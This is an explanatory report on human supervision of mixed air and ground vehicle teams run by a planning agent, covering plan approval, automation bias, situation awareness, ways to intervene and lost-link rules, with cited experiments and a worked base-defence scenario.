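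A developer who chose among these displays by participants' opinions would have rejected the one that worked best. The group that saw only the reason made the fewest wrong acceptances, but it gave the agent the lowest trust scores and rated its display less usable than the other two groups rated theirs. The differences in trust were small.

Wright and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the map showed possible hazards on both the original route and the agent's alternative. When people had this information, seeing the agent's reasons had little effect on how often they wrongly accepted its proposal. Showing the age of the report again seemed to do harm, since people who saw it decided faster and performed worse. Differences between individuals mattered more than in the first experiment. These results may mean that reasons help most when the operator has little other information, and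 that an operator with a good view of the situation can judge a proposal without them.

### False alarms and misses

An agent can propose something unnecessary (a false alarm) or fail to propose something necessary (a miss). *Effects of Unreliable Automation and Individual Differences on Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011) compared these errors in a simulation in which participants managed four ground robots with the help of an agent called RoboLeader. The agent's advice was either 60 or 90 percent reliable, and its mistakes were either mostly false alarms or mostly misses. In some scenes, friendly soldiers made the view more crowded.

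Whether the agent's mistakes were false alarms or misses affected how well participants found targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation. All three tasks depend on visual scanning, so the effect probably comes from where each kind of mistake leads people to look. False alarms reduce compliance, the willingness to act on what the agent proposes. After many of them, an operator may ignore proposals or check each one at length. Misses reduce reliance, the willingness to leave things alone while the agent is silent. An operator who expects misses has to keep searching the map and the video as if there were no agent.

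The overall reliability figure does not distinguish false alarms from misses. Suppose an agent at the base assesses 20 stretches of road and is 90 percent reliable, so it makes two mistakes. If both are false alarms, the operator receives two needless proposals and can reject them, but if both are misses, no proposal appears on the screen to reject. At 60 percent reliability, the agent would make eight mistakes, and if all were false alarms, the needless proposals would seriously distract the operator.

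Approval therefore protects against false alarms and bad plans, but not against misses. For a danger such as a bomb in a parked truck, it makes sense to set the agent to propose too many inspections rather than too few, as long as the operator can dismiss a needless one quickly. The operator also needs time to look at the road without being prompted, and that time must be taken from other tasks. In this study, participants with better spatial ability were better at finding targets and editing routes, while those with better control of their attention coped better with the side tasks of answering messages and watching gauges.

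### How approval errors add up

Even a fairly good agent and a fairly careful operator will let some bad plans through. Suppose that 10 percent of the agent's plans are wrong and the operator catches 60 percent of those. The operator then approves the other 40 percent of the wrong plans, so 4 percent of all orders go wrong. Over 20 orders, if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is:

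1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.40)²⁰ = 1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56

The developers could improve the agent, or they could help the operator catch more:

| Change | Plans wrong | Wrong plans caught | Orders that go wrong | At least one in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% | 4% | 56% |
| Better agent | 5% | 60% | 2% | 33% |
| Better check | 10% | 80% | 2% | 33% |
| Both | 5% | 80% | 1% | 18% |
| Better agent, less careful operator | 5% | 20% | 4% | 56% |

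Halving the agent's errors gives the same protection as halving the share of errors the operator misses, but it leaves the operator with less work. The original agent gets about two plans in 20 wrong, and each wrong plan the operator catches has to be replaced. The better agent gets only about one in 20 wrong. If both improvements cost the same, it is better to buy the improved agent.

A higher catch rate is also worthless if the operator achieves it by rejecting more plans, right and wrong alike. In the study by Mercado and colleagues, people with the fullest display still rejected 11 percent of the right plans. At that rate, an operator who receives 18 right plans and 2 wrong ones would reject about two right plans, compared with about four if the display showed only the plan. The fuller display helped operators catch more wrong plans and reject fewer right ones, while urging them to be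 more suspicious would not do both.

The failures are again probably not independent. If the agent has the wrong location for the truck, several plans in a row may be wrong for the same reason, and an operator who misses the mistake once will probably miss it again. The average number of failures per mission would stay the same, but more missions would have none and a few would have several.

### Automation bias

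In the last row of the table, the agent makes half as many mistakes, but the operator checks its plans less as a result, so the mission is no safer than before. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what automation proposes without enough checking. It leads people to follow a proposal despite signs that it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the agent did not mention it. Wright and colleagues list inexperience, heavy workload and consistently reliable automation among the conditions that encourage such overtrust. A well-designed agent creates the last condition by being reliable. The agent was wrong about a third of the time in the Mercado study and the two convoy experiments on agent reasoning, so those results probably understate how often people would approve a good agent's rare wrong plans.

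Showing an alternative plan beside the recommended one might help, but the evidence is mixed. Mercado and colleagues always showed two plans, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether the second one helped. In the simulated battle that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo described, giving people three choices or a full ranking protected them from a wrong recommendation no better than giving them a single choice. Wright and colleagues suggest that more information about the surroundings can offset some of the harm done by ambiguous messages, but they base this on comparing two experiments with different participants.

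An alternative is most likely to help if it shows what the operator would give up by approving the recommended plan. Alongside the plan to send Air Two, the screen could show the option of waiting 12 minutes until a road aircraft has a fresh battery, which would leave both aircraft on the perimeter. The operator would then choose between an earlier look at the truck and better cover for the base. Showing two slightly different routes for Air Two would not present that choice.

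Having the agent restate the order helps the operator catch a different mistake, a misunderstood order. If the restatement comes from the completed form that the planner will use, the operator can see "five minutes" where the order was for fifteen. If a language model paraphrases the operator's words instead, the restatement may be right while the form is wrong. A restatement is level 1 information, and in the study by Mercado and colleagues, people who saw only the proposed plan rejected just 55 percent of the wrong ones. That study did not test restated orders, and its wrong plans came from outside information rather than misheard words, so the figure is only a rough indication that operators may miss errors in a restatement. Restating the order takes little effort and is worth doing, but it will not show the operator that a correctly understood order leaves the perimeter thinly guarded.

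A third remedy is to slow down approval when the stakes are high, for example by making the operator wait ten seconds or confirm twice. The experiments give little support for delay by itself. With better displays, participants in both the Mercado study and the first Wright experiment caught more wrong plans without taking significantly longer. In an earlier route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara describes, people spent longer at each checkpoint when they had more information, yet those who saw forecasts as well as reasons used more fuel than those who saw reasons alone. The fast, poor decisions in the second convoy experiment suggest that some people hardly deliberated, but a forced wait would not necessarily make them deliberate, because they could wait without examining the plan.

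It seems better to use the extra time for a specific question. Before Air Two leaves, the screen could prompt the operator to mark the part of the perimeter that may go unobserved longest. This takes a few seconds and requires looking at the map, and the planner can use the answer to route the aircraft that stays behind. The agent should ask such questions only about plans that take vehicles from another task or are hard to reverse. If it asked one at every battery change, the operator would soon answer as automatically as pressing "approve".

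## Keeping track of events while the agent directs the vehicles

Once the operator approves a plan, the vehicles may work for an hour without another order. Someone flying Air Two by hand would keep correcting for the wind, and would know from this alone that the battery was draining faster than usual. An operator who has delegated the flight sees an icon moving along a line and can still check the wind and battery figures, but nothing in the work requires it.

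When the agent directs the vehicles, the operator has attention to spare and receives summaries from the agent. A status line such as "Perimeter watch: running" takes a second to read and covers three vehicles, but its value depends on how the agent decides that the watch is running. If the agent's rule is only that two aircraft must be in the air, the line will stay the same even when both are circling the same spot.

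### Gains and losses in awareness

At the first level of situation awareness, perception, an operator who delegates to an agent usually follows more vehicles in less detail. Someone remotely piloting one of six vehicles knows its speed, heading and surroundings closely but may know almost nothing about the other five. With an agent, the same person can know roughly where all six are, but misses small signs that the software does not report, such as an aircraft climbing more slowly than it did that morning.

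The operator understands events less well because he or she no longer makes the decisions. When an aircraft turns around, the operator has to work out whether the cause was, for example, a low battery, a stronger wind or a new task, while a pilot who made the turn would already know. The agent can display the reason, and the operator has more time to think about it than a pilot would.

Software predicts some things better than people do. For example, it can work out when each of four batteries will run low while the operator is talking on the radio. But even if it forecasts correctly for every vehicle, it may leave out the effect on the base. An operator who stops making predictions also loses one way of noticing trouble, which is seeing that events differ from what they expected.

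### Four robots and eight

In 2010, Chen and colleagues measured how much operators knew when their team grew from four ground robots to eight. Half of the 30 participants worked with the RoboLeader agent and half without it. Each participant completed one scenario of about 30 minutes with each team size. The robots followed planned routes while the participants searched the video for ten armed insurgents and ten roadside bombs, clicking on a small picture to enlarge it.

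Six times in each scenario, an obstacle or an intelligence report meant that a robot needed a new route. Participants without the agent, RoboLeader, had to notice this and change the route themselves. Participants with RoboLeader could accept or change the new route it proposed. Each scenario also included five awareness questions, and the rest of the screen went blank while participants answered.

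| Average result | 4 robots, no agent | 8 robots, no agent | 4 robots, RoboLeader | 8 robots, RoboLeader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgents found, of 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Bombs found, of 10 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Awareness score | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 67.4 | 71.4 | 61.3 | 67.1 |

With both groups combined, participants found 23 percent fewer insurgents and 15 percent fewer bombs with eight robots than with four. Their awareness score fell by 47 percent, and their workload rose by 8 percent. All four differences were statistically significant. Relative to the variation between individuals, the fall in awareness was about three times as large as the rise in workload. How busy operators feel may therefore be a poor guide to how much awareness they have lost.

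Guessing may account for part of the fall in awareness. Several questions were about which robot had done something, and a guess is right one time in four with four robots but one time in eight with eight. By a rough calculation, guessing would explain less than half of the fall even if every question had been of this kind. Most questions concerned facts such as where the robots were, which area one had searched or which route the participant had last edited. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about perception but little evidence about whether people understood events or foresaw what would follow.

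RoboLeader shortened the average mission from 23.8 to 20.7 minutes but did not significantly change awareness, workload or the number of targets found. Participants who had the agent also enlarged the video significantly less often, which Chen and colleagues describe as complacency. However, their shorter missions left less time for enlarging it, and participants who did so more often did not find significantly more targets. Checking the video less could still be dangerous at the base, where an operator who seldom opens it is unlikely to see anything the agent has failed to report.

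### Out of the loop

Researchers call an operator "out of the loop" when automation has done the work for so long that the operator struggles to take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then made the system fail. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system worked.

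Boredom, too much trust and poorer feedback could each cause the loss, but Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing, since people who read a decision do not have to work it out. If so, a better display can solve only part of the problem, and the operator also needs some decisions to make.

Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which tested 30 people through several automation failures, awareness tended to be higher with more automation. To find the overall pattern, researchers combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises and defends that analysis. DOA, or degree of automation, rises when the software has more authority within one function,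 such as analysing information, or when it takes over later functions, such as choosing what to do.

With more automation, people performed better and had less work while everything functioned, but they were less aware of the situation and did worse when the automation failed. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The effect on awareness was weak, averaging −0.29 on a scale where −1 means that awareness always falls as automation rises and 0 means no relationship. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

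People's performance after a failure dropped most sharply when the software went from analysing information to choosing an action. At the base, this would mean going from marking the truck as suspicious to deciding which aircraft should inspect it. It makes sense to keep the operator involved at this point, but only two of the 18 experiments both tested this change and measured how well people took over.

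Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used laboratory tasks that students could learn in a few hours. Only four tested people who were not students. Three of those four measured awareness, and none found that it depended on the degree of automation. Two of the three involved unmanned aircraft, so they are closer to the operator's job than most of the others. However, the meta-analysis counted every difference that was not statistically significant as no difference, which could hide a modest loss of awareness in a small experiment.

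Jamieson and Skraaning also tested the claim with licensed crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports that the crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation. Their workload did not fall, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it would, and they did not handle failures any worse.

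Wickens and colleagues replied that a valve in the plant had failed, while the software helping the crews had kept working. Working software should make a broken valve easier to deal with. They also pointed out that the awareness questions were about which readings mattered, which a trained operator can know without knowing the current readings. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop. With eight crews in each arrangement, the experiment might also have been too small to detect a real effect.

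These objections to the nuclear study are strong, but they do not address the complaint about students. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown how far the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. Nevertheless, a U.S. Air Force summary of about four decades of research lists lower awareness among the main difficulties of automation. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a "conundrum" in which more reliable automation leaves operators less aware and less able to take over. An operator with six vehicles therefore has good reason to practise taking over. But the RoboLeader results suggest that adding vehicles harms awareness more than adding an agent that plans their routes does.

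### Showing vehicles, groups or tasks

A display can give each vehicle its own panel with a position, battery level and video picture. This suits an operator who wants to know about one vehicle, such as Air Two, but the operator has to combine information from six panels to learn whether any vehicle is watching the west fence. The RoboLeader experiment shows the drawback of this layout, because each extra robot added another picture to check.

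The map can also show the group as a unit. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, illustrates a display that can show individual robots or replace them with semi-transparent or solid graphics. At the base, one shape around the three perimeter vehicles would reduce clutter on the map. However, a solid shape looks the same whether the vehicles are evenly spaced or bunched at one end, so a semi-transparent one is safer.

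IMPACT, the US Air Force's base-defence station, has a task manager that shows one queue of tasks for the operator and another for the agent, and marks when each task starts, continues and stops. The operator can add tasks, hand them to the agent or take them back. A working agreement set beforehand determines which tasks the agent will pick up by itself and under what conditions. Starting a task can also open the parts of the screen that the operator needs for it.

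The software can add tasks by reading chat messages, which saves typing but can produce a wrong entry, so the chat window stays available for the operator to check entries against the original messages. In 2016 the default order was first come, first served, and the designers were still working on a way to rank tasks by priority. They expected the task manager to help operators remember unfinished work and to make clear who was responsible for it, but had not yet tested either claim.

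The task manager's main weakness for monitoring is that it can show a task as ongoing while the vehicles do it badly. "Perimeter watch: ongoing" shows that the agent has the job, but not how long each part of the fence has gone unseen. A display for the base should therefore colour each part of the perimeter on the map by the time since a camera last covered it. The operator could then check the coverage without working out what each vehicle is doing.

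### Alerts and interruptions

Operators cannot watch a display all the time, so the software has to draw their attention to some events. A useful ranking of alerts needs to account for both the possible harm and the time left to prevent it. If the software lists alerts in order of arrival, a minor fault from two minutes ago may appear above an alert that needs an answer now. If it ranks them only by seriousness, a possible bomb that the convoy will not reach for an hour may appear above a warning that an aircraft must turn back within a minute.

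The alert at the top of the list also influences the operator's decision. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Mosier and others in which aircraft pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately. They did not use all the available information and tended to rely on whatever stood out most. The top alert is designed to stand out. At the base, a low-battery alert should therefore also state which part of the perimeter the aircraft will leave uncovered, so that the operator does not treat it as a maintenance issue. This is a reasonable inference from the pilot study, which did not test ranked alerts.

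After an interruption, the operator has to find out what changed. If a call from the convoy took five minutes, a replay at ten times normal speed would take 30 seconds, and the operator would have to spot the important changes in it while the vehicles kept moving. A written list might contain four entries, such as "10:04, Ground Two stopped", and take ten seconds to read, but it would not show how the events related to each other on the ground. Chen and colleagues illustrate both a text history of events and a separate display for people returning from an interruption. A short list in which each entry opens a replay of those few seconds would combine the two approaches well.

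*Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)* (Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues, 2015) describes an Air Force project that went further by showing what the automation had been doing. One display added the automation's perceptions and decisions to the map, and another drew its current state as a diagram. Operators could watch the system's behaviour live or review it later. Hughes and colleagues expected this to speed up the operator's assessment and improve awareness, but they give no evidence that it did. For now, the main reason to use replay and event lists is that they seem sensible.

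### Air and ground vehicles on one screen

A mixed fleet is harder to monitor because the vehicles fail in different ways. If the operator looks away for two minutes, an aircraft flying at 72 kilometres an hour will travel 2.4 kilometres. A ground vehicle driving at 15 kilometres an hour will travel only 500 metres, but it may encounter obstacles such as a ditch, a closed gate or a parked car. Aircraft have fewer obstacles to avoid, but they cannot stop and wait for help when their batteries run low.

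For an aircraft, the operator most needs a forecast of where it will be and when it must land. With ground vehicles, it is useful to know when one is making less progress than expected. A vehicle that has not moved for a minute could be waiting for goats to cross or be permanently stuck, and its icon looks the same in both cases. The agent could alert the operator after a set time without progress and show the vehicle's camera feed in the alert.

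Air and ground vehicles also give the operator different views of the same place. An aircraft's video shows a truck's roof and the whole road around it. A ground vehicle's video can show the driver's seat and the underside, but a wall can block the view. An operator who switches between the two videos might mistake one truck for two. The operator can also confuse directions, because when a ground vehicle drives south, objects on the left of its video are on the right of a map with north at the top.

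Switching takes time and can make the operator lose track of the wider situation. In the convoy experiment, looking less at the map and more at the camera helped participants find targets, but an operator who concentrates on one vehicle's video could miss a change elsewhere. A small map beside the video, with the camera's field of view marked on it, would reduce that risk.

Labels can connect the map with the video. Chen and colleagues show a simulated aircraft video on which software has marked threats, landmarks, areas of interest and a runway. If a truck carries the same number on the map, in the aircraft's video and in the ground vehicle's video, the operator does not have to match the views by eye. But if the stored position is wrong, the label may be on the wrong vehicle. A virtual-reality display, as in DARPA's OFFSET programme, can show the map and the vehicles in one scene, but it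 does not correct a wrong position either.

### A stalled vehicle and a gap in the fence

Suppose two aircraft, Air One and Air Two, circle the base perimeter half a lap apart. Each lap takes eight minutes, so an aircraft passes every point every four minutes. Ground Two watches a ditch on the east side, where trees block the view from the aircraft's usual route. At 10:04, Ground Two gets stuck on a low wall, and the agent proposes sending Air Two to circle low over the ditch. Because Air Two would still be part of the perimeter watch, the agent treats this as a routine replacement and gives the operator 20 seconds to veto it. The operator is studying the parked truck and lets the time pass.

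Air One now covers the rest of the perimeter alone. It passed the west fence at 10:02 and will pass again at 10:10. It has to leave at 10:12 for a battery change, which takes six minutes including the flights to and from the base. It will then continue its lap and reach the west fence at 10:24. Nobody will see that fence for the 14 minutes after 10:10, although the agent has made a sensible decision at each step.

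A poor display and a good one could both be accurate at 10:05:

| Level of awareness | Poor display | Good display |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | "Ground Two: stopped. Perimeter watch: running, 2 aircraft" | "Ground Two stuck at east ditch since 10:04. West fence last seen 10:02" |
| Understanding | Air Two's icon is circling, with no reason given | "Air Two is covering the ditch for Ground Two. Air One has the rest of the perimeter alone" |
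| Foreseeing | "Air One: battery change 10:12" | "West fence unseen from 10:10 to 10:24. Normal interval 4 minutes" |

The poor display contains most of the facts needed to predict the gap. To use them, the operator would have to notice that Air Two was no longer following its lap, remember that the aircraft normally shared the west fence, and connect this with a battery change listed under another vehicle. Few people would do that while examining a truck. The first row could even reassure the operator, because it shows two aircraft still in the air and the perimeter watch still running.

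The good display shows the operator the combined consequence of the three events five minutes before the long gap begins. This alert should rank above the one for Ground Two, which is stuck but already has a replacement. The operator may still accept the gap, perhaps because soldiers can see the west fence from a tower that is not in the agent's data.

With the poor display, the operator might also never learn of the gap. By 10:24 Air One is back at the west fence, and the log shows a stalled vehicle, a replacement and a battery change, but no alert about the perimeter. If nothing came over the fence, the operator would have no reason to think anything had gone wrong, and the agent would handle the next stall the same way.

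## Stepping in, and what happens when the link is lost

An operator who learns at 10:05 that nobody will watch the west fence from 10:10 to 10:24 can accept the gap or step in. The operator might tell the agent that the fence matters more than the ditch, order Air Two to the fence, or fly the aircraft there by hand. Any of these could shorten the gap, but they differ in how much work the operator has to do and how much of the plan the agent has to redo.

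### Six ways to step in

The table runs from the lightest way to the heaviest, with invented orders for the base:

| Way to step in | Order at the base | What the agent does with the rest of the plan | How the operator knows it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a priority | "Perimeter before road" | Recalculates all assignments | A list of vehicles that changed task, or "no change" |
| Add a constraint | "Keep away from the farm" | Checks every route, including those in progress | New routes, and a warning if a vehicle is already there |
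| Reassign a vehicle | "Air Two to the west fence" | Finds cover for the old task or reports a gap | Air Two reports the new task and turns |
| Reject the next step | "Don't send Air Two" | Keeps the current step going and proposes another | The timeline shows what will happen instead |
| Take one vehicle by hand | Operator steers Ground Two off the wall | Plans without that vehicle and keeps others clear of it | A "manual" label, and the vehicle responds to the controls |
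| Stop everything | "All stop" | Issues no new tasks until the operator lifts the order | Each of the six vehicles confirms separately |

An intervention that takes little effort can still have a large effect. The operator can raise the perimeter's priority with one press, but this could pull three vehicles off the road. Steering Ground Two away from its wall takes minutes and moves only that vehicle, by a few metres. Before a new priority takes effect, the agent should therefore show the operator which vehicles would move.

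The agent needs a fallback when the operator rejects a step. For example, if it proposes a battery change for Air One and the operator refuses, the battery still runs down, so the agent has to show what will happen instead and when it needs another answer.

When the operator takes manual control of a vehicle, the difficult part is handing it back to the agent. By then the vehicle has moved and has less battery, so the agent should make a new plan from the vehicle's current state instead of resuming the old one.

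The commander should decide beforehand what each vehicle does on an "all stop" order. An aircraft cannot simply halt, and a ground vehicle may halt in the middle of the convoy's road.

For all six, a button that changes colour confirms only that the operator pressed it. The display should show whether the station has sent the command, the vehicle has received it or the vehicle is carrying it out.

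### Whether there is time

An intervention works only if the operator and the vehicle can complete it before the chance has passed:

time needed = notice + understand + decide + command + vehicle response

Two moments from the stalled-vehicle example show how this works: the 20-second veto on sending Air Two to the ditch, and the warning at 10:05 about the west fence. Air One passes that fence at 10:10, so another aircraft has to arrive by 10:14 to keep to the normal interval of four minutes. Air Two is on the opposite side of the base and needs four minutes to fly half a lap. The other times are invented:

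| Step | Veto the move to the ditch | Send Air Two to the west fence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 8 s | 20 s |
| Understand | 15 s | 25 s |
| Decide | 10 s | 30 s |
| Command | 3 s | 10 s |
| Vehicle response | 0 s | 240 s |
| **Time needed** | **36 s** | **325 s** |
| **Time available** | **20 s** | **540 s** |

The veto would come too late even if the operator noticed the proposal instantly, because the other steps take 28 seconds. A longer window would help but leave the ditch unwatched for longer. For a move like this one, it is better to let the agent send the aircraft at once and make it easy to call back, since an aircraft that turns around after 30 seconds has lost little. If a step is hard to undo, the agent should wait for approval instead of acting when the veto window ends.

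The operator has 215 seconds to spare in covering the fence and can start as late as 10:08:35. Flying takes about three quarters of the time needed, so quicker controls would save little, and an early warning would help much more. If the operator notices the problem only when Air One leaves at 10:12, Air Two will arrive at 10:17:25 and the fence will go unseen for nearly seven and a half minutes, which is still about half the original gap. In either case, the operator has to accept leaving the ditch unwatched.

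Designers should not use average response times to set how long an operator has to step in. An operator who has been out of the loop needs longer to understand what is happening, and the average would be too short for many interventions.

### What people added to a planner at MIT

Stepping in is worthwhile only if the operator does better than the agent would have done alone. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Participants supervised four simulated vehicles: a helicopter-type aircraft, a fixed-wing aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles had to find and track moving targets and neutralise hostile ones.

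Each vehicle ran its own copy of the decentralised planner. The vehicle calculated how much each task would improve its own plan and sent that figure to the others as a bid. The highest bidder got the task, and bidding continued until no two vehicles had the same one. Planning ten tasks for four vehicles took less than a second. The operator chose which tasks belonged in the plan, and the vehicles allocated them among themselves. Before approving a plan, the operator could drag a task into it and see what the planner would have to remove.

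A planner alone cannot run a mission that requires human approval, so the researchers had one person act as a perfectly obedient operator. In 27 trials, this person accepted every plan without changes and never added a search. The comparison group also approved plans, but changed about 30 percent of them and could choose other places for vehicles to search. In both groups, the station offered a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds during ten-minute missions.

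| Measure | People guiding the planner, compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every interval |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more at 30 and 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 |
| Time that targets were tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets neutralised | No significant difference |

The planner's short search range helps explain the gain. Each vehicle looked only four waypoints ahead because the calculation grew so quickly with distance, so it could keep searching nearby while a promising area further off went unvisited. People could see the whole map and judge when to go back to a place. A planner on a faster computer could look further ahead, so people's advantage might be smaller today.

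The 50 percent figure also comes from a favourable sample. Thirty-one people took part, but Cummings and colleagues analysed only the nine who had looked at new plans when prompted. These nine had performed significantly better than the other 22. The figure therefore shows what a cooperative operator can add, but is weak evidence about the average one.

Tracking and neutralising targets depend on fast, exact calculation. The experiment only partly supports the usual view that people have nothing to add to these tasks, because it gave participants few ways to help. They could affect tracking only by searching for targets that the vehicles had lost. Once somebody had marked a target as hostile, the software positioned the armed aircraft by fixed rules. The planner alone also tracked targets between 79 and 99 percent of the time, which left limited room for improvement.

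### Changing the objectives during a mission

Adding a search changes one task. Clare and colleagues used the same simulator to test a broader intervention, in which the operator changed the planner's objectives. The planner could weight five objectives: covering new ground, carrying out the operator's own searches, tracking targets, destroying hostile ones and saving fuel. Thirty people took part, in three groups of ten. One group could not change the objectives, one could select one at a time, and one could select any combination.

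Each person ran two 20-minute missions. The rules of engagement stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other, for example with an order to stop searching widely and track known targets closely.

The three versions produced no significant differences in overall mission performance. However, people who could combine objectives answered more questions about the mission correctly, were more confident and rated their own performance higher than people who could not change objectives. Being able to change objectives did not increase workload.

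People limited to one objective changed it an average of 28.3 times per mission, or about every 42 seconds. Those who could combine objectives made an average of 12.4 changes, or about one every 97 seconds. Someone who wants to track targets and save fuel can select both and let the planner run, but someone limited to one objective has to keep switching between them.

The restricted group did find more targets in the first five minutes than either of the other groups when the changing rules called for a wide search. But three of its members later destroyed a hostile target while the rules forbade it. Nobody in the other groups did this. Clare and colleagues suspect that all the switching made errors more likely, though they could not rule out inexperience or too little training. The evidence is also limited, since only three people made the error. At the base, the operator should be able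 to rank the perimeter, the road and battery use together. The agent should keep any prohibition separate from that ranking, so that changing a priority can never lift it.

### The cost of stepping in too often

A planner that can produce a new plan every few seconds encourages constant changes. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found that rapid replanning could cause high workload and make the whole system perform worse. Operators who ignored the planner's prompts and made their own rapid changes increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

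One possible remedy is to let operators set the pace of the prompts. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) describes an experiment in which 29 people could use a dial to set the time between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds, or switch the prompts off. Each person ran three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They used the dial in 62 percent of the missions, and workload did not differ between the starting intervals.

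Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time in missions that started with prompts every 30 seconds. Many stayed close to the starting interval, but it made no significant difference to how often, on average, they opened the planning screen. This suggests the interruptions themselves may have hurt performance, although the average prompting interval over a mission did not correlate with performance. The safest conclusion is that the default interval matters, because operators may not correct a bad one.

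Frequent changes also waste the vehicles' time. If Air Two flies three minutes towards the truck before the operator calls it back, the round trip uses six minutes of battery and Air Two inspects nothing. Three such changes would use 18 of its 35 minutes of flight time. A simple protection is to offer a new plan only when it is clearly better. The MIT station set the threshold at a predicted improvement of 10 percent in the experiment with the obedient operator and at 5 percent in the one with changing objectives. Warnings of urgent danger should still reach the operator at once.

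### When a vehicle loses its link

An operator can't step in if the order doesn't reach the vehicle. Jamming, hills and faulty radios can all cause a lost link, and the vehicle then has to follow a rule that somebody gave it beforehand. Suppose Air Two loses contact at 10:40, after ten of its fifteen minutes over the truck. It needs 8.5 minutes to fly home around the village and, with the reserve untouched, has 16.5 minutes of flight left. Four rules would lead to different results:

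| Rule | What Air Two does | Back at base | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Circles until 10:48 in case the link returns, then flies home | 10:56:30 | Stays longer than the operator approved |
| Return | Leaves at once | 10:48:30 | A short break in contact ends the inspection |
| Continue | Finishes the remaining five minutes, then flies home | 10:53:30 | Nobody can change the task if the truck moves |
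| Abort | Ends the task and lands at the nearest safe place set beforehand | When someone collects it | Somebody may take the aircraft first |

Continuing is the best choice for filming a truck, because the task is harmless and almost finished. Holding suits a ground vehicle, which uses little power while parked, unless it is blocking the convoy's road. If a jammer caused the break, holding keeps the vehicle inside the jammed area, while returning may restore contact. Aborting makes sense when the vehicle is damaged or can no longer tell where it is. The rule for a lost link should depend on the task and the vehicle, and the operator should see it when approving the plan.

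A vehicle that loses its link should keep the authority to finish what the operator has approved, within the limits that applied at the time, but it should not gain authority to do anything new. Air Two, for example, must still avoid the village on its way home. Decisions that need approval have to wait. So do those that the operator could normally veto, because 20 seconds of silence do not mean that the operator agreed if the agent could not reach them. A commander could make exceptions in advance, such as letting the agent replace an aircraft with a low battery.

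If vehicles using the MIT planner lost contact with the ground station, they carried on with the last approved plan and could swap tasks among themselves, but new tasks still needed the operator's approval. Their bidding for tasks guarantees a plan without conflicts only if messages can pass between all the vehicles, directly or through others. A vehicle that has lost contact with the whole group may continue a task that the others have reassigned.

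At 10:40, the agent cannot determine whether Air Two is circling, flying home or on the ground. It should arrange the perimeter watch as if Air Two were not coming back, while keeping other aircraft away from the height and route that Air Two may be using. It can safely send a second aircraft to the truck at another height, which would at worst duplicate some video. It cannot safely treat a new order to Air Two as received. Commands also need an expiry time. Otherwise, an order sent at 10:41 to move closer to the truck could arrive at 10:50, when Air Two is on its way home, and turn it around with too little battery.

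The MIT display showed uncertainty about targets by greying out parts of the map. Once a target was out of sight, the uncertainty about its position grew at a rate that depended on its last known speed. When the uncertainty became too large, the software counted the target as lost and the vehicles went back to searching for it. The planner did not account for uncertainty about the position or condition of its own vehicles.

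After two minutes without contact, Air Two could be anywhere within 2.4 kilometres of its last position. Its lost-link rule narrows this down, since it should be over the truck until 10:45 and then on a known route. The map at the base needs to distinguish the expected position from the last confirmed one. It could use a dashed icon for the expected position and a faint solid icon for the confirmed one, each with its time. An ordinary icon that keeps moving along the planned route would be the worst choice, because it looks like live tracking.

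The Pentagon's guidance for its 2026 orchestrator challenge addresses this danger. According to Breaking Defense, companies had to show operators both the state of communications and what the vehicles were doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". The guidance also warned that an orchestrator might eventually have to run without access to the cloud. If an orchestrator depends on a large language model in a distant data centre, losing that connection would leave the operator with working radios but no way to give spoken orders.

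One wrong word on the screen can lead the operator to believe that a vehicle is under control when it is not. Suppose Air Two loses contact at 10:40 and the operator presses "stop" at 10:41. If the screen changes to "Air Two: stopped", the operator may tell soldiers that it is safe to approach the truck. A better message would be "Air Two: no contact since 10:40. Stop order not delivered. Expected to leave the truck at 10:45." The operator would then know that the aircraft is acting on old orders, and for how long.

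### Failures in trials

Three US Navy drone boat trials went wrong between May and July 2025, and only one failure has a published finding about its cause.

In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software when the boats rejected their inputs and idled. Crews worked overnight to tow them ashore and finished at nine the next morning, according to *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a Law in Action blog post based on a Wall Street Journal report. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The post does not explain why the boats rejected their inputs. Idling, a form of holding, may be the safest response for a single boat, but the group of idle boats became a possible hazard to other vessels.

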